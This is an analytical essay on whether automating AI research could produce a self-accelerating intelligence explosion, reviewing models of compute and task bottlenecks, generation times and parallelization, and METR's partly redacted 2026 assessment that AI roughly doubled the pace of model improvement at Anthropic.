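Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, first work out which values of σ would allow self-sustaining acceleration. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1 and labour has a third of the weight, r must exceed 3, which is equivalent to the correction Ho and Whitfill made. If σ is below 1, discoveries would have to get easier as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

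Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from what companies buy. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If its relative price halves, a cost-conscious company should buy four times as much of it per researcher when σ is 2, but only 41% more when σ is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu looked for this response in data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024.

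They fitted the data in two ways. In the compute version, the inputs are researchers and raw computing power, and σ is estimated at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes the two strong substitutes. In the frontier-experiments version, the inputs are researchers and the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest training runs, and σ is estimated at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

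The same purchases support opposite conclusions depending on whether they are compared with the price of computing power or the price of a frontier experiment. A given amount of computation became cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace researchers. But training runs grew faster than chip prices fell, so an experiment on the scale of the largest run became more expensive relative to wages. Since companies spent a growing share of their money on computation even as these experiments became more expensive, they probably have no good replacement for them.

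Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The compute version uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression changed σ enormously, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right input.

The frontier-experiments version has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, a ratio that The Information, a technology news site, had reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments each company could run therefore never changes in their data, although it is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The equation fits 98% of the variation in the data, but the training figures appear on both sides of it, which makes the close fit less impressive.

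The true ratio has probably changed over time, which makes an error in it more harmful. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* puts OpenAI's spending on research and development computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI also notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates "training" from "research" in its accounts.

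The compute version's result is not entirely secure either. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried, and σ was 2.30 when they used only DeepMind's data, which has the best wage figures. But when they calculated chip prices differently, σ fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. At that value, with equal weights, research output could still rise to a ceiling of over 300 times its present level, so the shortage would hardly matter until AI had transformed the field.

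### Whether useful experiments must keep growing

If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a constant size, the compute version is closer to the truth, and a fixed stock of chips would not necessarily stop the loop. Chan and colleagues conclude from Whitfill and Wu's data that a software-driven explosion is not possible if useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. They describe the evidence on whether experiments must grow this way as mixed.

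Companies spend heavily on experiments. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Most of the rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Anthropic spent at least 66% of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company does not say how it divides that between training and research.

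These figures show that experiments are valuable, but not that they are irreplaceable. A company might spend nine-tenths of its computing budget on experiments either because researchers cannot progress without them or because chips are a cheap way to save researchers' time. The totals also don't show how large the individual experiments were.

Research into the sources of past progress gives better evidence that size matters. An earlier estimate was that the training efficiency of language models improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for this improvement by removing well-known innovations from a small model and measuring how much more computing power it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the computing power needed by a factor of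 less than ten. Including published estimates for other innovations, such as better data, brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

Most of the missing progress seems to appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. A modern transformer needed about an eighth as much computing power as an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better level. The researchers extended these trends to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that switching from LSTMs to even an early transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 352. That switch and a better balance between model size and data together account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

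On this account, much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries was the growing benefit of one discovery, the transformer, as companies bought more chips. The efficiency of recent models relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. A company with a fixed stock of chips would lose this kind of progress. It could still benefit from a new invention as important as the transformer, since it would already be working at a scale where such inventions help.

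Recognising the invention might be the harder problem. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a change could look modest or even harmful in a small test and still greatly improve a large run. The transformer is a poor example of this, because it beat the LSTM about eightfold even in their small tests, and its lead grew as the models got bigger. Their method also depends on extrapolating from small runs. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, yet they estimated the transformer's advantage at the scale of 2017 as 77-fold, not far from the 60-fold that other researchers had derived from historical models. Their extrapolation to 2023 is less secure, and they caution that it depends on how accurately they measured the LSTM's trend.

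Extrapolating from small runs has also gone wrong in practice. Chan and colleagues say researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and cite as evidence two sets of scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting a model's performance from its size, data and computing power. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published one set in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the other in 2022. But the second set corrected the first, which had recommended too little data for large models, partly because it was based on small ones. Small runs had given useful guidance, but larger ones were needed to reveal the mistake. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023 models.

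Better extrapolation from small runs would help a company with a fixed stock of chips, though perhaps only once. If runs a thousandth of the frontier size are informative enough, the company can do a thousand experiments with the computing power of one frontier-size run. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed reduction of this kind in the computing power each experiment needs doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To keep the loop accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs. Some improvements don't need a large run at all. For instance, researchers can use a few chips to test whether a new program produces the same results faster.

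### Whether better software would make experiments cheaper

The most promising way around the shortage is for the loop itself to reduce the computing power that experiments need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so companies might keep speeding them up. If a company can train a given model with half the computing power, it can also test an idea on that model with half as much. Doubling software quality would then double both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles research output whatever σ is, so an acceleration would again require only that r exceed 1.

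Chan and colleagues explain why more efficient algorithms may not overcome a shortage of computing power. The algorithms that let experiments run on less computing power also let the company train a more powerful frontier model on the same chips. If an experiment has to resemble the new frontier model to be informative, it still takes up as large a share of the company's chips as before, so the company can run better experiments but not more of them.

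The truth may lie between these cases, but there is not much room between them. If r is 1.39, research effort has to grow by 65% to keep progress steady while software quality doubles. The doubling lets the same chips do twice as much work, so a company can run 65% more experiments only if the size of each one grows by no more than about 21%, measured by the computing power the old software would have needed to run it. If useful experiments grew in size faster than that and researchers could not find substitutes for them, progress would slow.

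A company could also look for more chips. Going by the figures in its filing, Anthropic could increase its computing power for training, research and internal use by at most half if it stopped serving customers. Renting could add more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so taking over the rest would have given it seven to ten times as much. Even that would be a one-time increase, and rivals would be bidding for the same chips. Steady growth in the world's supply would do more to relieve the shortage, but an acceleration that depended on that growth would no longer come from software alone.

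### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group innovates. Randomizing the budgets would help separate the effect of computing power from other advantages, since a company's best-funded teams may also have the best people or the most promising ideas. They also propose taking algorithms that work in small training runs and testing them in larger ones. If most carry over easily, computing power is probably less of a bottleneck than it seems.

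A third proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely if most of the progress came from data. Existing estimates vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues report that the developers of one recent dataset claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency, while most older web datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another.

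The budget experiment would be more informative if it also varied labour, which is now easier because a company can run as many copies of an AI agent as it can afford. With ten times as many agents and the same computing power for experiments, research output should rise about 4.3-fold if σ is 2 but only 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5, assuming labour and computing power have equal weights. The organisers would then have to test the winning ideas in much larger models, because tricks that work only in small models would make computing power look easier to replace than it is.

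This last step is the main practical obstacle because, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, testing an idea at the frontier takes as much computing power as a frontier training run, which few organisations have. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted the programme was feasible and suggested studying the barriers to automating research instead, such as how much data AI systems need to learn a task. Such studies would help show whether AI can do the research, but not whether millions of capable AI researchers would lack the computing power to run their experiments.

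Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of their own. Companies could also provide evidence without new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems. Records of each experiment's size, and of which experiments led to changes in the next model, would be even more relevant to the dispute. If the experiments that mattered stayed about the same size while the final training runs grew many times larger, a fixed stock of chips would be much less of an obstacle than the frontier-experiments estimate implies.

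## Whether tasks AI cannot do, and steps that take time, would slow the loop

A company's AI researchers could be held back even if it has plenty of chips. Some research tasks may need people long after AI has taken over the rest, and some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are.

### The last 5% of the work

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, and AI can do the work that fills 95 of them. If AI does its part ten times as fast as people, the project takes 14.5 hours, which is about seven times as fast. Even if AI does its part instantly, people still need five hours for the rest, so speeding up the AI's part can make the project at most 20 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

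A ceiling of 20 would rule out self-sustaining acceleration. But like the ceiling of 32 in the chip-shortage example, it would still allow a large improvement in software quality before harder discoveries slowed progress again.

The figure of 20 also assumes that nothing can make up for the five human hours. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones treats this as varying between fields. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

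### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli built a model of this kind for AI research. He separates two kinds of progress that the standard growth equation combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. By this definition, an AI that starts writing better code with the same computing power has become more efficient, not more capable, because it could already write code.

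As AI takes over tasks, the human researchers move to the ones it cannot do. How much this achieves depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily more work on one research task makes up for less work on another. If σ is zero, research needs every task in fixed proportions and the ceiling of 20 applies. If σ is 0.5, Tadepalli's formula reduces to:

research output = 1 ÷ (α²/X + (1 − α)²)

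Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, X is the amount of AI labour as a multiple of the human staff, and output is 1 when the staff work alone. If AI can do more tasks than it has the labour to cover, people do some of those tasks and output is 1 + X. The table shows the results.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
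| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 95% | 11 | 87 | 294 | 400 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

A company moves right along a row as AI gets cheaper to run, and down a column as AI gets more capable. If AI can do only half of the tasks, going from ten times the staff to a thousand times adds almost nothing, because the work still has to wait for people to do the other half. With only ten times the staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% also achieves nothing, because the same labour is spread over more work.

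Tadepalli proves that self-sustaining acceleration requires both kinds of progress to outpace the rising difficulty of discoveries. The share of tasks done by humans must keep shrinking quickly enough, but it never has to reach zero.

With 95% of AI research automated, the ceiling is 400 in the table, 20 when σ is zero, and more than 2,000 when σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline. He took 0.61 from a model of the wider economy, so the effect of leaving 5% of AI research to people is uncertain by a factor of at least a hundred.

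He then estimates from recent data that AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Each doubling of research effort has therefore produced about 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely above the threshold of 1. The estimates behind the efficiency figure range from growth of about 9% a year to more than threefold. An explosion occurs in none of his simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

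For capability, he uses METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. In the 96 tasks he analyses, each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. He attributes a little under half of the recent growth in task length to software and the rest to computing power. Even so, capability passes its threshold easily, with a central estimate of 3.45. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and capability alone prevents an explosion in only 7%.

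This result, that the loop need not stall on tasks AI can't do, assumes that a task is hard for AI only because it is long. But deciding which of three puzzling results deserves a month of follow-up might take an expert an afternoon, and AI could still be bad at it after mastering month-long programming projects. If such tasks make up a few per cent of research, the human share of the work will stop shrinking at that level and the ceiling will return. Testing the assumption would require a list of research tasks and a record of which ones AI has taken over. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its own research work into 378 categories and rated how far each is automated, but has published only the totals.

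### Help from hardware

Even if automating software research alone didn't make progress accelerate, automating some chip research as well might. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network in which progress in one field makes researchers in other fields more productive. They identify two ways automation can offset the rising difficulty of discoveries. Advances in one field can speed up research in others, as when better chips run more AI researchers, who then improve both software and chips. Automation can also raise economic output, which pays for more research.

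As a simplified example, suppose AI supplies 60% of the input to software research, r is 1.39, and σ is 1. The loop's strength is then 0.6 × 1.39, or about 0.83, and progress slows. If AI also supplies 10% of the input to chip research, where r might be about 5, that adds 0.5, because the amount of AI labour depends on software quality multiplied by computing power. The total of 1.33 is above the threshold, even though people still do most of the work on chips.

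If σ is below 1, fixed shares like these are not enough, because the human tasks matter more as AI labour becomes plentiful. Automation would have to keep spreading, and the outcome would depend on how fast it spread.

Davidson and his co-authors use "explosive" to mean faster than exponential, which doesn't specify a timescale. New chips and data centres are slow to build, so an acceleration that needed them could be explosive in this sense and still take many years to become dramatic.

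### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard equation leaves out a limit on how much research can happen at once. A manufacturer that doubles every input can at least double its output, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if the work can be split into different useful tasks that can be done at the same time and then combined.

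His example is a robot factory trying to raise its productivity. No number of extra engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they must find, build and test possible improvements, probably several times over. Better tools can shorten the process. For instance, a good simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once.

Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and gives Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. In his model, research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the available labour or the capacity to use it all at once. He thinks labour has usually been scarcer. If so, research teams seldom reached the other limit, and the historical record can't show where it lies.

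In the 17-month calculation, each doubling of software quality supplies 100% more AI researchers, and 65% more would be enough to keep the pace steady. Suppose the number who can usefully work at once is the tighter limit. If that number also doubles, the calculation still holds. If it grows by 74%, each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and nine doublings take about 30 months. If it grows by 65%, progress doesn't speed up, and if it grows by less, progress slows. An r above 1 would then no longer be enough to predict an explosion, though an r below 1 would still rule one out.

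Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has a limit of this sort. The first is that some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening a single run takes better technology. A company also couldn't skip the sequence by trying every possible setting of the model at once, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings.

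The second reason is coordination. A million researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. AI systems have a large advantage because new copies start with everything the old ones have learned, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But their similarity to one another is a handicap. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, although he thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

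Trammell still expects automated research to accelerate innovation greatly, and his limit applies to the number of researchers, not to how clever each one is. He says the rate at which the limit rises has barely been studied. One way to measure it would be to give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, for the same length of time and see when additional agents only duplicate work. A short, fixed period would help distinguish duplication from the gradual exhaustion of easy discoveries.

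### Why a fixed generation time rules out a singularity

An improvement does not speed up research until a system that includes it is in use. Ord builds his model around that delay. He replaces the smooth curve of the economists' equation with a series of steps, where each step is one pass through the loop that takes a certain time and ends with a certain gain.

Suppose every generation takes three months, and each one squares the score of the last. A system that starts at 10 goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. After two years its score has 257 digits. That growth is extremely fast, but it is not a finite-time singularity, because only a finite number of generations can happen by any given date, and each makes a finite gain. The same is true if a generation takes a minute, as long as generation time has a fixed minimum above zero.

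Now suppose, as in Solomonoff's series, that each generation takes half as long as the one before: 3 months, then 1.5, then 0.75 and so on. These times add up to 6 months, so an infinite number of generations would fit into that period. Even if each generation gained only one point, the score would pass every limit before the 6 months were over. Ord proves that a singularity of this kind requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an infinite one, so even enormous gains cannot produce it if the generation times shrink too slowly.

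Whether growth can reach a singularity is a poor guide to how fast AI would improve. If the first generation takes 3 months, the second 3/2, the third 3/3 and so on, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity, yet the millionth generation arrives after about three and a half years. If each divisor is raised to the power of 1.01, the total becomes finite and a singularity is possible, but only after about 25 years.

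Growth can also be faster than exponential without a singularity in a smooth model. Ord's example is:

dA/dt = A·log A

The percentage growth rate here is log A, which keeps rising, but slowly, because each tenfold increase in A adds the same amount to it. He suggests this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. Their total contribution would then be A·log A. The table compares this growth with exponential growth and with an equation that does have a singularity. All three start at 10 with the same growth rate, using logarithms to base 10.

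| Equation | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = A | 16 | 27 | 74 | 1,484 |
| dA/dt = A·log A | 17 | 35 | 242 | 590 million |
| dA/dt = A²/10 | 20 | infinite | – | – |

In the middle row, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A itself is an exponential of an exponential. In smooth models, this double exponential growth is a narrow special case, because replacing A·log A with A to the power of 1.001 is enough to produce a singularity. With a minimum generation time, it becomes the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth. Even A², which produces a singularity in a smooth model, gives only double exponential growth when applied in equal time steps.

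A few measures of AI could reach infinity without anything strange happening. Ord mentions the average time between a system's errors, which becomes infinite if the system stops making errors. Measured as accuracy, the same change is a rise to 100%. METR's task length behaves somewhat similarly, so an infinite value would mean that AI had mastered METR's type of task, not that it had become infinitely intelligent.

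Ord thinks the process as a whole could plausibly go through three phases. First, generation times would fall as AI took over from people, and progress would speed up. Once generation times could fall no further, growth would settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate. Eventually, growth would level off as the remaining improvements ran out.

### How long a generation takes in practice

AI development contains many loops of very different lengths. In Ord's examples, a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, a better method of pre-training takes months, and a change to the scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, takes seconds. The quickest loops affect only a small part of the system. An agent that kept rewriting its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model inside stayed the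 same.

The largest training runs already take three months or more. In 2025, Emberson and Edelman, whom Chan and colleagues cite, forecast that these runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027. Better software could also shorten them, but any efficiency gain used to save time can't also be used to train a model more. If training becomes four times as efficient, a company can produce the same model in a quarter of the time, put four times as much effective training into a new one in the same time, or do twice as much effective training in half the time.

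Upgrading an existing model could be quicker than training a new one. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Davidson, Denain and others concluded that capabilities can rise significantly without expensive retraining. If most of the gains come from such upgrades, the effective time between generations could be weeks.

Adding a delay to the 17-month calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose AI researchers make discoveries continuously but benefit from them only when the company upgrades the whole workforce at the end of each cycle. The starting assumptions, including an r of 1.39, stay the same.

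| Time between upgrades | Months for nine doublings of software quality | Average pace in the cycle that completes the ninth |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 17 | 11 times today's |
| 1 month | 21 | 6 times |
| 3 months | 27 | 3.5 times |
| 6 months | 36 | 1.9 times |

Without any acceleration, nine doublings would take 40.5 months. A three-month delay therefore removes more than a third of the time saved, and its effect on the pace is even larger. Researchers use up the easier discoveries during each cycle without getting better at finding the next ones. At 3.5 times today's pace, a year's worth of progress takes three to four months, and the pace would still rise by about a third with each further cycle if r stayed the same.

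Burtsev shows that, with a fixed delay, the growth rate of a small lead in capability cannot exceed the logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the lead takes at least six months to double, no matter how many researchers the company adds or how much research they do in the meantime.

The limit is less restrictive when the feedback is strong. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the delay is half a year, and the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. That is shorter than a single cycle, so the systems working on this final stretch had not yet benefited from any progress made during it. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate a rapid transition and did not estimate it from data, so the scenario shows that a long cycle is compatible with an explosion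 but is not evidence that one will happen.

### Years of progress in months

A literal singularity would require the time between AI generations to shrink towards zero, and nothing known about training, testing or making chips suggests that it could. This matters little in practice, because hardly anyone expected infinite intelligence. Ord himself warns that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year and bring many of the same dangers.

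Each of the limits makes that tenfold pace harder to reach. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, AI must do at least 90% of them. If upgrades come only every three months, each must deliver as much progress as 30 months bring today, which is a hundredfold improvement in software. AI researchers would have to find all of it before benefiting from any of it. If upgrades came monthly, each would need less than a fivefold improvement. Years of progress could fit into months much more easily if companies can keep upgrading the models they already have than if every important gain must wait for the next large training run.

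## How far AI has sped up AI research so far

AI companies already use AI to help their researchers improve AI, so their records should show whether that improvement is speeding up. METR, the group behind the task-length measure, examined Anthropic's records. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Both the estimated speedup and AI's role in it are very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version.

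### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to end it. The blogger thezvi quotes their list of evidence in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, lines of code, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic also lent METR the two researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive.

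METR worked only from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

The scores of those models were still the most valuable part of the data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Looking only at released models would have missed the months when AI helped most. Employees may be able to use a model for research long before customers get it, if customers ever do, so METR used the date when most of the staff got access to each unreleased model.

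METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic invited the assessment and controlled what METR could publish from it, but METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions.

### About twice the old rate

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That is as much benchmark progress in one year as the company made in the previous two, from October 2023 to October 2025, according to a passage of the assessment quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

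The true uncertainty is larger than that interval. Brinsa points out that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the effect of choosing which models to include. It is also calculated for only one way of building the scale. An index that combines easy and hard benchmarks needs an assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks. When a new model solves ten problems that its predecessor could not, the gain looks small if those problems are only slightly harder than the ones the predecessor solved, and large if they are much harder. When METR tried other assumptions, its estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Chalmers had the same difficulty with the proportionality thesis, which could hold on one scale of intelligence and fail on another.

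The comparison also depends on whether Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was typical, and METR warns that it may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 20% higher than its recorded one, for instance, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.6.

Another possibility is that Anthropic made one large jump and then carried on at its old pace. Thezvi, who is convinced that progress is accelerating, concedes that the released models alone could fit this explanation, with Claude Mythos as the jump. The unreleased models make this explanation less likely because they continue the steeper trend.

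Anthropic's own estimates have risen as it added newer models. Thezvi reports a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the September system card (the technical report accompanying a release) for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher, at 1.9, which it attributes to including newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The three estimates rely on much of the same data and all fall within METR's interval, so they are not separate measurements of a rising speed.

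METR's main conclusion is therefore a judgement based on more than the index. Most of the project's staff thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Some of the team disagreed. The conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks, in which the goal is clear and someone can check the result. A model could improve rapidly at these without getting much better at deciding which experiment to run next. However, METR found some evidence that the index has at times understated how much models have improved outside benchmarks.

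The result surprised many people who follow this subject closely. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because discoveries get harder and progress depends heavily on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. An estimate that goes against its makers' expectations is somewhat more credible, but this supports the direction of the change more than its size.

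### How much of the increase came from AI

METR is confident that more computing power did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's training compute had not started to grow faster. That leaves new staff, better data, better organisation and AI itself as possible causes.

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

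The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all the research. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI has made research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The table gives the same calculation for METR's lower and higher figures.

| Current pace compared with the old one | Pace without AI, if AI caused 80% of the rise | Factor by which AI multiplies the pace |
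|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Most of this help came from AI working as an assistant. Brinsa describes a researcher whose colleagues once left some ideas untested because programming each one could take up to two days. With AI's help, they now test far more. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

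This is a plausible account of how AI could speed up research without replacing researchers, and it suggests where the gains might run out. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in an afternoon still has to wait for the chips to run them, and all ten ideas may fail.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and mark which findings depended on it.

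McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The second reason is serious, because methods for speeding up AI research would be useful to every competitor. But it also means that companies may be least willing to publish the most important evidence about whether an explosion is under way.

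Readers can compare the scores of released models, but they cannot work out which changes produced the speed-up or see all the grounds for the 80% estimate. Thezvi notes that Anthropic also cut the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reports no sign that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It says it has little confidence in this finding because its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information. Without the analysis, outsiders cannot judge whether the last change of view was right.

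Publishing more might not have produced agreement. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. A second group with the same access could at least show whether other competent people would reach the same conclusion. McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

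### The August risk report

Anthropic had already described its speed-up in an August report on the risks of its models. According to Brinsa, the public version described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two.

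METR read both the public and private versions, and calculated from figures in the private one that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL reports that METR found the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and thought the company had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's safety policy.

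Current methods cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, because a different assumption about task difficulty can move the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9. A company that has to decide whether it has crossed such a threshold will usually be able to defend an estimate on either side. The August report was consistent with Anthropic's own central estimate, but it presented a very close result as a clear one.

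### Code, productivity, research and benchmarks

Anthropic's published speedup figures differ because they describe different stages of the work. Its engineers produce eight times as much code as they did in 2024 and its staff feel twelve times as productive, but its models improve only about twice as fast.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, mostly because Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

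In a personal note that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with, Kwa (2026) estimated how much an eightfold increase in code would raise a researcher's total output. Assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, every model he tried gave a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because researchers also need ideas and results. If, for example, each 1% increase in code raises research output by a third of 1%, eight times as much code doubles output. Kwa's conclusion depends on his assumption about the code, because if AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and output in this example rises by a factor of about 1.6.

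Individual productivity is harder to measure because most of the evidence is self-reported. In informal Slack emoji polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their work about twelvefold on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

Programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, each working on a large open-source project to which they had contributed for years. The programmers listed real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI tools for. The programmers expected the tools to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster (IBM, *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, in Japanese).

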